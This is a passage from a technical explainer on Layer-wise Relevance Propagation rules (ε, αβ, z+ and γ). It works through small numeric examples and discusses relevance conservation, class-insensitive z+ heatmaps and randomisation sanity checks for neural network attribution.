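which is about 0.001 after ten layers. Balduzzi and colleagues proved this result by counting the paths through the network that are active for both inputs.

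Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay. The correlation then falls as (3/4)^L, to about 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, it falls more slowly, as the inverse square root of the depth. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network that also multiplies each layer's own output by 0.1 before the addition.

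Their paper's results also apply to the basic rule, although the paper isn't about LRP. On ReLU networks the rule multiplies each input by a derivative, so if the derivatives resemble noise, the relevances do too. This differs from amplification, which can occur in a single neuron and for a single input. It also differs from an unbounded message, because the derivatives in the calculation keep the same variance at every depth.

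The result may not apply directly to trained networks. The analysis describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. It also assumes that two inputs share only a quarter of the neurons in each layer, whereas two nearly identical photographs share almost all of them. The noise on VGG-16 switched about one ReLU neuron in 77,000 and changed the heatmap by 1.5%, far less than unrelated gradients would have. Shattering is a plausible reason why heatmaps from the basic rule look noisy, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the noise in a trained network comes from shattering.

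### Adding a constant to the denominator

The ε-rule adds a positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Here sign(z_j) is 1 if z_j is zero or positive, and −1 if z_j is negative. The absolute value of the denominator is therefore |z_j| + ε, which is at least ε. For a fixed R_j, the absolute value of a message is at most |z_ij| · |R_j| / ε.

The sign is necessary because adding ε to a negative z_j would move it closer to zero. With z_j = −2 and ε = 1, the denominator should be −3. Without the sign it would be −1, and the messages would be twice as large as under the basic rule. The formula in the Julia-XAI documentation omits the sign. The omission hardly matters for hidden ReLU neurons, which have no relevance when z_j is negative, but it could matter for a negative class score or for activation functions such as GELU.

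The ε-rule does not conserve relevance. In a network without biases, the contributions to neuron j add up to z_j, so its messages add up to

|z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

and the loss is

ε / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

A neuron whose pre-activation is as large as ε loses half its relevance. At 9ε it loses a tenth, and at ε/9 it loses nine tenths. If the neuron has a bias b_j and z_j is positive, Bach and colleagues give the total missing from the inputs as (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε) · R_j. Because ε is added to b_j in this formula, it is in effect an additional bias that exists only in the backward pass, and its share of the relevance goes to no input.

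On ReLU networks, the rule also has a simple description in terms of derivatives. As before, R_j = z_j c_j for every active neuron, although c_j is no longer exactly the derivative. The message becomes

R_i←j = z_ij · z_j / (z_j + ε) · c_j

Adding up the messages and dividing by a_i gives

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · z_j / (z_j + ε) · c_j, over the active neurons j

This is the chain rule, except that an active ReLU neuron multiplies the derivatives it passes on by z_j / (z_j + ε), a damping factor between 0 and 1. The ε-rule is therefore gradient × input with a damped backward pass.

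The damping factor approaches zero as an active neuron approaches its switching point, so the relevance the neuron passes back falls continuously to zero, without the jump that the basic rule makes there. This decline happens over a range of pre-activations comparable to ε, so if ε is one millionth, the change is continuous in theory but still looks like a jump in practice. Max-pooling can still cause jumps, as it can under the other rules.

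### The example with ε = 1

Suppose the output layer uses the basic rule, so h1 and h2 again have relevances of 1 and 3. The ε-rule with ε = 1 then applies only to the layer below:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | (10/2) × 1 = 5 | (−9/2) × 1 = −4.5 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 3 | (2/4) × 3 = 1.5 | (1/4) × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 4 | 6.5 | −3.75 | 1.25 |

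The inputs receive 6.5 and −3.75 instead of 12 and −8. These values add up to 2.75, so 1.25 of the score is lost. They happen to be close to the Shapley values of 7.5 and −3.5, but the ε-rule doesn't guarantee this, and another value of ε would have moved them further away.

The jump between x2 = 1.11 and x2 = 1.12 also nearly disappears. The relevance of x1 falls from 1.61 to 1.51, whereas under the basic rule it fell from 12 to 2.

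Using ε = 1 in the output layer as well would multiply every relevance by 4/5, because there is only one output neuron and its pre-activation is 4. The inputs would receive 5.2 and −3. This would not change the ranking of the inputs or the appearance of a heatmap scaled by its largest value.

The table shows two weaknesses. First, h2 loses more relevance than h1, even though its contributions don't cancel. The damping factor depends on the size of the pre-activation, not on the contributions that produced it, so a neuron with a single contribution of 0.1 gets the same damping as one with contributions of 10 and −9.9. A neuron with contributions of 1,000 and −990 amplifies far more strongly than h1, but because its pre-activation is 10, it keeps ten elevenths of its relevance at ε = 1. The ε-rule reduces amplification only to the extent that neurons with strong cancellation also have small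 pre-activations.

Second, the result depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. If we multiply the weights into h1 by 10 and divide its weight to the output by 10, the network's score for each input doesn't change, and neither does the basic rule's heatmap. But h1 now has a pre-activation of 10, so with ε = 1 it sends about 9.09 and −8.18 instead of 5 and −4.5. The ε-rule therefore lacks the basic rule's implementation invariance. Choosing ε in proportion to the average pre-activation of a layer would help if the whole layer had been rescaled, but not if only one neuron had.

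### Tiny and large constants

With ε in the lower layer only, the example gives these relevances:

| ε | x1 | x2 | Sum | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11.03 | −7.21 | 3.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 6.5 | −3.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.37 | −0.59 | 0.78 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 3.90 |

A tiny ε only prevents division by zero. Julia-XAI uses 10⁻⁶ by default. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 10⁻⁹ in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*. They studied networks that represent data in a curved space suited to hierarchies, and applied standard LRP rules to the ordinary layers. At 10⁻⁹, a neuron with a pre-activation of 1 loses a billionth of its relevance. The ε-rule is then practically the same as the basic rule and, on a ReLU network, as gradient × input.

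One of their experiments fits this expectation. On recordings from electrodes in the brain, they used the ε-rule with ε = 10⁻⁹ in the ordinary layers. In a test that removed the most relevant electrodes first, their method scored 0.313 and gradient × input scored 0.303, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. On images of digits, where they used the γ-rule in those layers, the two methods' scores were much further apart. The comparison is only suggestive, because the data and networks also differed and the hyperbolic layers had their own rule.

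A large ε is meant to remove noise by suppressing neurons with small pre-activations, including those close to switching, while leaving the strongly active ones. The size needed depends on the network. In the example, ε = 1 is large for h1, but it would be negligible if all the pre-activations were in the thousands. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a heatmap was made with the ε-rule unless they also know the value of ε and the typical size of the pre-activations.

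As ε becomes much larger than every pre-activation, the messages approach z_ij R_j / ε, and all relevances shrink at the same rate. Dividing the heatmap by its largest value hides this shrinkage, so the heatmap can look clean even when the relevances account for almost none of the score. In the example, x1's relevance is −1.5 times that of x2 at ε = 0, and the ratio approaches −2.67 as ε grows. Compared with the basic rule, the limiting pattern weights each neuron's messages by its pre-activation, so h2 counts three times as much relative to h1.

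The loss also accumulates with depth. If each layer kept three quarters of the relevance it received, about 6% would remain after ten layers.

### Accounting for the lost relevance

The simplest way to deal with the loss is to report it. If we treat ε as an additional bias, we know its share at each neuron exactly, and these shares and the relevances of the inputs add up to the score. In the example, x1 would receive 6.5, x2 −3.75 and ε 1.25. This accounts for the whole score, but the 1.25 is still not attributed to any input.

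One could instead multiply the heatmap by a factor that restores the total. In the example, the factor is 4/2.75, and the inputs get about 9.45 and −5.45. The ranking is unchanged, but a reader may now think the heatmap accounts for the full score. Rescaling is also risky when positive and negative relevance nearly balance. The sum left after damping may then be close to zero, which makes the factor very large, or have the opposite sign to the score, which flips the sign of every relevance value.

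Restoring the loss at each neuron separately does not work at all. To make the messages of neuron j add up to R_j again, one would divide them by z_j / (z_j + ε). In a network without biases, this gives

[z_ij / (z_j + ε)] / [z_j / (z_j + ε)] = z_ij / z_j

which is the basic rule. The loss can't be separated from the denoising, because both come from the same damping factor.

This limits what a more general theory can do for the ε-rule. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) defines relevance using normalised quantities from the start. Its basic unit is a joint relevance for neurons in all layers of the network, and standard LRP and several of its extensions follow from it. A theorem shows that this joint relevance is the normalised version of the older relevance of a "walk", a path through the network with one neuron per layer, if the propagation rule and the output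 relevance satisfy certain constant-sum conditions.

The ε-rule does not generally have constant sums. In the example, h1 passes on half of its relevance and h2 three quarters, so no common factor relates the damped messages to normalised ones. Normalising the messages separately for each neuron gives the basic rule again, as above. The framework clarifies what a conserved relevance is, but it offers no obvious way to keep both the damping and the full score. Xiong and colleagues cite the framework as a starting point for explaining paths and interactions in hyperbolic networks. With their own constant of 10⁻⁹, almost no relevance is lost.

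They also give a reason not to judge a rule by conservation alone. One of the rules they examined conserves relevance exactly, yet gives different heatmaps for two implementations of the same function. A small, known loss of relevance may be acceptable if it makes the heatmap more stable. The more serious limitation of the ε-rule is that it shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so h1 sends x1 and x2 relevance in the proportion 10 to −9 whatever the value of ε. Changing that proportion requires a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently, such as the z+-rule or the γ-rule, or one that replaces the denominator, as Gibaru and Nyiri did in an earlier rule called relative LRP.

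## Separating positive from negative contributions

Three rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, which changes the proportion in which h1 divides its relevance between x1 and x2. The αβ-rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately, the z+-rule ignores the negative ones, and the γ-rule enlarges the positive ones. All three limit the large messages that near-cancellation causes. But they also lose or distort negative evidence, and a heatmap without negative evidence may look almost the same for every class.

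### The αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ-rule together with the ε-rule, as a second way to keep messages bounded. Write z_ij⁺ for a contribution that is positive and z_ij⁻ for one that is negative, with 0 in place of the other. Let z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ be the sums of each kind at neuron j, with the bias added to the sum that matches its sign. The rule is

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j

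with α − β = 1 and β at least 0. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, because the second divides one negative number by another. In a network without biases, the positive contributions together get α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones get −β times, regardless of how large either group is. The absolute amount of relevance can therefore grow by a factor of at most α + β. With α = 2 and β = 1, that is 3, whereas the basic rule multiplies it by 19 at h1.

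Papers use two sign conventions for the rule. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so their β is −1 where the formula above has 1. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses the same form, while *Playing the network backward* uses α − β = 1. The difference matters when copying parameters from a paper. Bach and colleagues illustrate their version with α = β = 1/2, which would give x2 a positive message of 0.5 from h1, although its contribution there is −9. In their version, β has to be negative for negative contributions to count as negative evidence.

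### The z+-rule in the example

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+-rule. Suppose the output layer again uses the basic rule, so h1 has a relevance of 1 and h2 has 3. At h1, only x1 has a positive contribution, so it gets all of h1's relevance. At h2, both contributions are positive, so the split is again 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. In total, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 1, which add up to the score of 4.

These values are much smaller in magnitude than the basic rule's 12 and −8, but x2 now counts as evidence for the class, even though setting it to 0 would raise the score from 4 to 12. This happens because x2 lowers the score only through h1, where its contribution is negative and so gets no relevance under the z+-rule.

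Under the z+-rule, a neuron's shares are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. A random walker starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, choosing each neuron with a probability equal to its share. In the example, the walker reaches x1 with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4, and x2 with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities by the score gives 3 and 1 again. Zhang and colleagues published this random walk in 2018 under the name Excitation Backprop, and *Playing the network backward* points out that it is the same rule as z+. The z+-rule also follows from a Taylor approximation at each neuron, which the next section covers.

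### Where the αβ-rule fails to conserve relevance

With α = 2 and β = 1, the lower layer of the example gives these messages:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2 × (10/10) × 1 = 2 | −1 × (−9/−9) × 1 = −1 | 1 |
| h2 | 3 | 2 × (2/3) × 3 = 4 | 2 × (1/3) × 3 = 2 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The relevances add up to 7 instead of 4. At h1, the doubled positive part and the negative part leave 2 − 1 = 1, as they should. But h2 has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive part, so it passes on twice the relevance it received.

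Bach and colleagues' description of the rule as one that does not leak relevance is correct only where a neuron has contributions of both signs. Where one sign is missing, the formula divides 0 by 0, and the result depends on the software. *Playing the network backward* adds a small ε to both denominators and describes this as common practice. A missing negative part is then 0/(0 + ε) = 0, which gives the result in the table. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the manual for the LRP package Zennit, also describes a stabiliser for the denominators of the package's rules, so a missing negative part is also 0 there.

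The surplus can build up across layers. If the output layer also used α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs' relevance would double to 12 and 2, a total of 14 for a score of 4, because both contributions to the output are positive. Average pooling replaces a group of activations with their mean. After ReLU, all its contributions are positive or zero, so the rule would also double the relevance at every active pooling neuron. Zennit's ready-made LRP settings avoid this by dividing relevance at such layers in proportion to the inputs.

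A negative bias doesn't solve the problem for the inputs. If h2 had a bias of −0.001, the bias would receive the whole negative part, about −3, and the inputs would still receive about 4 and 2. Relevance is conserved only if the bias counts as an input.

One could also fall back on the z+-rule wherever a neuron has no negative contributions. In the example, x1 would then get 4 and x2 would get 0, which add up to the score. But this leaves a jump. Suppose the weight from x2 to h2 were −0.001 instead of 1. The contributions to h2 would be 2 and −0.001, and the second, however tiny, would get the full negative part:

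| Weight from x2 to h2 | Message from h2 to x1 | Message from h2 to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 3.998 | −1.999 |
| 0, plain αβ-rule | 4 | 0 |
| 0, with the fallback | 2 | 0 |

Changing one weight by a thousandth changes x2's message by about 2 under either version. With the fallback, x1's message also jumps.

Baldassarre and Azizpour had this kind of problem with graph networks, which take in a set of objects and the connections between them. One of their networks predicted how well a molecule dissolves in water from its atoms and bonds. They found the αβ-rule with β ≠ 0 "quite unstable" when inputs or weights contained zeros, which was common in their data. They encoded categories such as atom type as one input per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others, and they trained with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The encoding and the penalty both leave a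 neuron with few nonzero contributions, which can easily all have the same sign. They switched to the ε-rule with a constant of 10⁻¹⁶. They don't report measurements of the instability or trace its cause, but the jump in the table would explain it.

These problems all arise because α and β are fixed. A neuron assigns its negative contributions a total of −β times its own relevance, whether they add up to 9 or 0.001 in magnitude. Some later rules therefore choose α and β separately for each neuron.

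### The γ-rule

Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method, present propagation rules designed for different layers, among them the γ-rule. It adds γ times the positive part of each weight before dividing:

R_i←j = a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

Here w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of at least 0. The enlarged weights are used only in the backward pass. A tutorial from TU Berlin treats the basic rule, the ε-rule and the γ-rule as versions of one formula that differ only in how they transform the weights and what they add to the denominator. This makes the γ-rule easy to program, because the code only has to run the layer once more with altered weights and divide the relevance by the result.

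With γ = 0.25, the contribution of x1 to h1 grows from 10 to 12.5, while that of x2 stays at −9. They add up to 3.5, so h1 sends 12.5/3.5 = 3.57 to x1 and −9/3.5 = −2.57 to x2. At h2, both contributions grow by the same factor, which cancels, and the messages remain 2 and 1. The inputs get 5.57 and −1.57. Other values of γ give the following relevances:

| γ | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 12 | −8 | 4 |
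| 0.25 | 5.57 | −1.57 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.82 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 0.91 | 4 |
| No limit (z+-rule) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

As γ grows, the positive part dominates the denominator, and the share of the negative contributions shrinks towards zero. The γ-rule therefore interpolates between the basic rule and the z+-rule, and it conserves the score for every γ.

It does so because the weight it gives to negative contributions depends on how much of them there is. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones, and suppose there is no bias. The positive contributions together get

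(1 + γ)P / ((1 + γ)P − N)

times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones get

−N / ((1 + γ)P − N)

times. The two always add up to 1. At h2, N is 0, so the positive contributions get exactly what the neuron holds. A negative contribution of −0.001 would also get only a tiny share, so the jump that troubles the αβ-rule doesn't occur.

The same formulas limit the remaining amplification. Because P is larger than N for every active ReLU neuron, the absolute amount of relevance grows by a factor of less than (2 + γ)/γ. This limit is 9 for γ = 0.25 and 3 for γ = 1, the same limit as for the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. It also smooths the jump in the messages when a neuron switches off. When x2 is 1.11, h1 has a relevance of 0.01, and at γ = 0.25 it sends about 0.05 to x1 and −0.04 to x2. Under the basic rule, these messages were 10 and −9.99 just before the neuron switched off.

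Unlike the ε-rule, the γ-rule doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron. Multiplying all the weights into h1 by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10. The rule's weakness is that γ has no natural value, even though the choice of γ can change the sign of an input's relevance. In the example, x2 counts against the class when γ is below 0.8 and for the class when it is above.

None of the three rules is implementation invariant. According to Zennit's manual, two consecutive linear layers give a different heatmap under some rules from a single layer that computes the same function. For example, a two-layer network with inputs x1 = x2 = 1 can compute u = x1 + x2 and v = x2, then output u − v. The output equals x1, so x2 has no effect on it. In a single layer, x1 would get all of the relevance under any of the rules that conserve it. In two layers, the z+-rule gives all of the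 relevance to u, which splits it equally, so x2 gets 0.5. With γ = 1, x2 still gets 0.33. Only the basic rule fully cancels x2's contributions through u and v, giving 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. The most common practical case is batch normalisation next to a linear layer, and Zennit offers a tool that merges the two before it computes relevance.

### Negative activations

The γ-rule is meant to enlarge positive contributions, but it enlarges positive weights, which has the same effect only if no activation is negative. This is true after ReLU, but many networks receive normalised images in which dark pixels have negative values, and GELU and tanh neurons can output negative numbers.

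Consider a neuron with two inputs of −2 and −1 and weights of −2 and 3. The contributions are 4 and −3, so the pre-activation is 1 and the basic rule gives shares of 4 and −3. The γ-rule leaves the first contribution alone because its weight is negative, and enlarges the second, which is the negative one:

| γ | Altered contributions | Sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and −3 | 1 | 4 and −3 |
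| 0.25 | 4 and −3.75 | 0.25 | 16 and −15 |
| 1/3 | 4 and −4 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 4 and −6 | −2 | −2 and 3 |

At γ = 0.25, the rule makes the cancellation worse. At γ = 1, the denominator has changed sign, and the input that raised the pre-activation gets negative relevance.

A generalised form looks at contributions instead of weights, and enlarges those that have the same sign as the pre-activation:

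R_i←j = (z_ij + γ z_ij*) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj*) · R_j

Here z_ij* is the contribution z_ij if its sign matches that of z_j, and 0 otherwise. If the neuron has a bias, the denominator treats it the same way. The denominator can then only move away from zero. In the example, γ = 0.25 turns the contributions into 5 and −3, with shares of 2.5 and −1.5, and γ = 1 gives shares of 1.6 and −0.6. With ReLU activations throughout, the formula is the same as the original.

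The z+-rule has to select positive contributions, as the formula in *Playing the network backward* does, rather than positive weights. Even then, it goes wrong where the pre-activation is negative. Suppose a class has a score of −2, from contributions of 3 and −5. The z+-rule gives all of the relevance, −2, to the neuron that contributed 3, and none to the neuron that made the score negative. The generalised γ-rule would enlarge the −5, and as γ grows, the relevance it assigns to that neuron would approach the whole −2.

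### Why z+ heatmaps can lose the class

The z+-rule has a more serious problem that is visible only in deep networks. For a given input, each step of the backward pass multiplies a layer's relevances by a matrix. Each column lists the shares of one upper-layer neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. In the example, the columns are (1, 0) for h1 and (2/3, 1/3) for h2. No entry is negative, and without biases each column sums to 1. Propagating through several layers multiplies the relevances by the product of these matrices.

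Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that these products tend towards a matrix of rank one. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, so multiplying it by any relevances gives a multiple of that vector. The choice of class determines the relevances that the last layer sends down. If the product of the matrices for the layers below has rank one, this choice affects only the scale and perhaps the sign of the heatmap, and dividing by the largest value removes the scale.

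A small case makes the effect concrete. Suppose four layers have two neurons each, and all share the same matrix, with the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
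| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 |

Two classes that start with no relevance in common end with nearly identical relevances. Each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after four layers the difference is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 of its original size. Both classes approach (4/7, 3/7), the vector that the matrix leaves unchanged.

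For larger matrices that vary between layers, the argument is geometric. The relevance vector that leaves a layer is a combination of the columns of that layer's matrix with non-negative weights, so it lies in the cone that the columns span. The next matrix combines vectors from inside this cone, and the new cone is narrower. Sixt and colleagues proved that the cone shrinks to a single direction if the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. In their simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast.

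Under the basic rule, the columns also add up to 1 but can contain negative entries. In the example network, they are (10, −9) for h1 and (2/3, 1/3) for h2. The basic rule therefore multiplies the difference between relevance that starts at h1 and relevance that starts at h2 by 10 − 2/3 = 9.33, while the z+-rule multiplies it by 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The cancellation that makes the heatmaps so noisy thus also keeps the heatmaps for different classes distinct.

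Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes only a tendency, and the rate of convergence depends on the architecture. Convergence is fast in dense layers, which mix all neurons. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so relevance may converge at each position while its distribution over the image still depends on the class. The matrices also contain the activations for the given image, so heatmaps of different images differ even after full convergence. Each heatmap can still outline the objects in its image, but it no longer depends on which class is being explained.

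### How strong the effect is in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used 200 photographs to measure the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. They also tested a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers.

For one photograph, the z+ heatmaps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" look identical. After both were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences, was 0.000371.

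They then compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including the z+-rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others, including the basic rule.

A third experiment used the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, to check whether the heatmap changes. Heatmaps from the same group of methods still had an SSIM close to 1 after several convolutional layers of VGG-16 were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z+ heatmaps, as the theory predicts, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted heatmaps and kept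 the higher SSIM.

In the most direct measurement, Sixt and colleagues tested the methods without using class scores. They replaced the relevances of an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated both sets downwards, and recorded the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Apart from the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, every method they tested reached at least 0.99, though one setting of the αβ-rule converged less strongly on VGG-16. On the small network the median for the z+-rule was above 0.999999, so the problem can arise even when a network isn't very deep.

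Sixt and colleagues also tested the cause using DeepLIFT, which handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets negative weights turn one into the other. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well. This is better evidence for the role of signs than the comparison between methods, which differ in many other ways.

Researchers had noticed the insensitivity to class before, but it is easy to overlook. Sixt and colleagues note that the usual test images contain only one class of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right whichever class it was computed for. They also concede that the insensitivity may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features can be enough to explain the prediction, and little in the image supports a competing diagnosis.

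### Keeping some negative evidence

The case against z+ heatmaps relies on the theorem, but it also assumes that a single heatmap should reveal the class by itself and that a heatmap that survives changes to the upper layers can't be faithful. Critics and defenders of the rules have questioned each of these points.

The obvious remedy is to allow negative entries in the matrices. The αβ-rule with α above 1 and the γ-rule with a finite γ both introduce some, so the theorem, which assumes there are none, no longer applies. In the example network, the γ-rule multiplies differences by 2.90 for γ = 0.25 and by 1.15 for γ = 1, compared with 0.33 for the z+-rule.

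But negative entries don't guarantee that the classes stay apart, because that depends on how much the matrix's columns differ from one another. A matrix with the columns (1.2, −0.2) and (0.9, 0.1) has a negative entry and still multiplies differences by only 0.3. Sixt and colleagues found that the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, its most common setting with negative evidence, still converged on real networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and values large enough to prevent it made the heatmaps rather noisy. They did not test the γ-rule. Its negative shares are largest at neurons with strong cancellation, which should help preserve differences, but the example is too small to show whether a typical value of γ is enough in a deep network.

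Another remedy applies the basic rule to the dense layers at the top and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. This keeps the dense layers, which mix fastest, from converging. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16 under this combination, the heatmaps did change, but mainly in how bright each region was. The details within a region stayed the same because the convolutional layers determined them. The combination did not prevent convergence on ResNet-50, because that network has only one dense layer and the averaging step below it passes the same values back to every position.

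### Subtracting the heatmap of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, took a different route. They found that LRP heatmaps hardly distinguished between classes and proposed contrastive LRP, which computes two heatmaps and subtracts one from the other. In the version that Sixt and colleagues analyse, the first heatmap starts from the score of class k, and the second from the scores of all the other classes. After dividing each by its own sum, the method keeps the positive part of the difference:

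max(0, R(k) / Σ R(k) − R(not k) / Σ R(not k))

*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), a later account of the method, describes the second heatmap as the explanation of an imaginary opposite concept. It reports that contrastive LRP gave better explanations than plain LRP in visual and quantitative comparisons.

According to this reply, the heatmaps do converge, but a single heatmap doesn't have to identify the class. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's cancels what they share and leaves a remainder that depends on the class. In the four-layer case, class A minus class B gives (0.0081, −0.0081), and the positive part is (0.0081, 0). Dividing this by its largest value gives (1, 0), the values class A started with.

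The recovery is complete here only because the case has two neurons and no noise. The method enlarges a difference of less than 1% of each heatmap to full brightness, along with any rounding error or other noise of that size. With more neurons, the differences between classes can also converge. If every layer had the same matrix, the part of the difference that shrinks most slowly would eventually dominate, and most contrastive heatmaps would show the same pattern or its negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore object that subtraction leaves the convergence in place. They also dispute Gu and colleagues' explanation that the backward pass lacks information about which ReLU neurons and pooling inputs were active.

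Contrastive heatmaps also do not divide up the score, which was the original aim of LRP. The two normalised heatmaps each add up to 1, so their difference adds up to 0 before the negative part is removed. The result indicates where the evidence for one class exceeds the evidence for the others, which may be more useful when a photograph contains both a cat and a dog.

A contrastive version of Excitation Backprop performs the subtraction only in the last dense layer, which introduces negative entries into the matrix there. This also makes the heatmaps more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues expect the effect to fade in a network with several dense layers below that one.

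### What a randomisation test can establish

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption that a faithful heatmap must change greatly when the upper layers are randomised. They started from the finding that several LRP rules did badly in the randomisation test but clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a deletion test that replaced the most relevant regions with blurred ones.

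Part of their explanation concerns the measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero too. A method that produced fresh random noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect result in the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as the work on shattered gradients found, so gradient-based heatmaps get good results partly because they are noisy.

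The rest of the explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their weights, and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the network can't respond to it whatever g is, so the pixel's relevance should stay at zero. Binder and colleagues gave the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth five different sets of random weights and computed heatmaps for each set with a mixture of rules, mainly the γ-rule in the convolutional layers. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, while grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant.

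Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights and two groups of inputs, one with activations at least K times as large as the other. They use the tail of a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, to bound the chance that the weaker group contributes more in total. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the weaker group has a hundred times as many members, so strong activations are less certain to dominate when weak ones greatly outnumber them.

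Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. A heatmap that changed completely would therefore overstate the small change in the network.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomisation, as Binder and colleagues conclude. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and that the test can be a yes-or-no check of whether it does. Their criticism weakens the randomisation experiment by Sixt and colleagues more than the other experiments. Noise may explain the low SSIM of the basic rule, but not an SSIM near 1 between the heatmaps of two different classes. Random upper layers and skip connections don't explain that result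 either, because the network is intact and only the class changes. The cat and dog classes depend on different features in the upper layers, yet the z+ heatmaps for a cat and a dog in one photograph were nearly the same on VGG-16.

*Playing the network backward* adds that similar heatmaps can come from different calculations. It treats the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the inputs, and measures the distance between these distributions rather than between heatmaps. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their heatmaps looked alike. The finding fits the rank-one argument, since relevances that differ in the upper layers can converge in the lower ones. The finding helps researchers who examine the paths, but not those who see only the heatmap.

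*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods that modify backpropagation show which information in the input the network used, rather than a score for each input. A heatmap could then be correct even if it hardly changed with the class. This defence is hard to reconcile with the purpose of LRP, which is to divide a particular class's score among the inputs. The z+-rule conserves that score exactly but assigns it in nearly the same proportions for every class. The argument has not changed LRP's reputation much. Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation, although their example is guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, rather than LRP.

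## Contribution compared with what: biases, zero and root points

The αβ-, z+- and γ-rules change the relative weight of positive and negative contributions, but like the basic rule, they give no relevance to an activation of zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded and on the network's biases. Other rules use a reference point other than zero.

### How recoding an input changes its relevance

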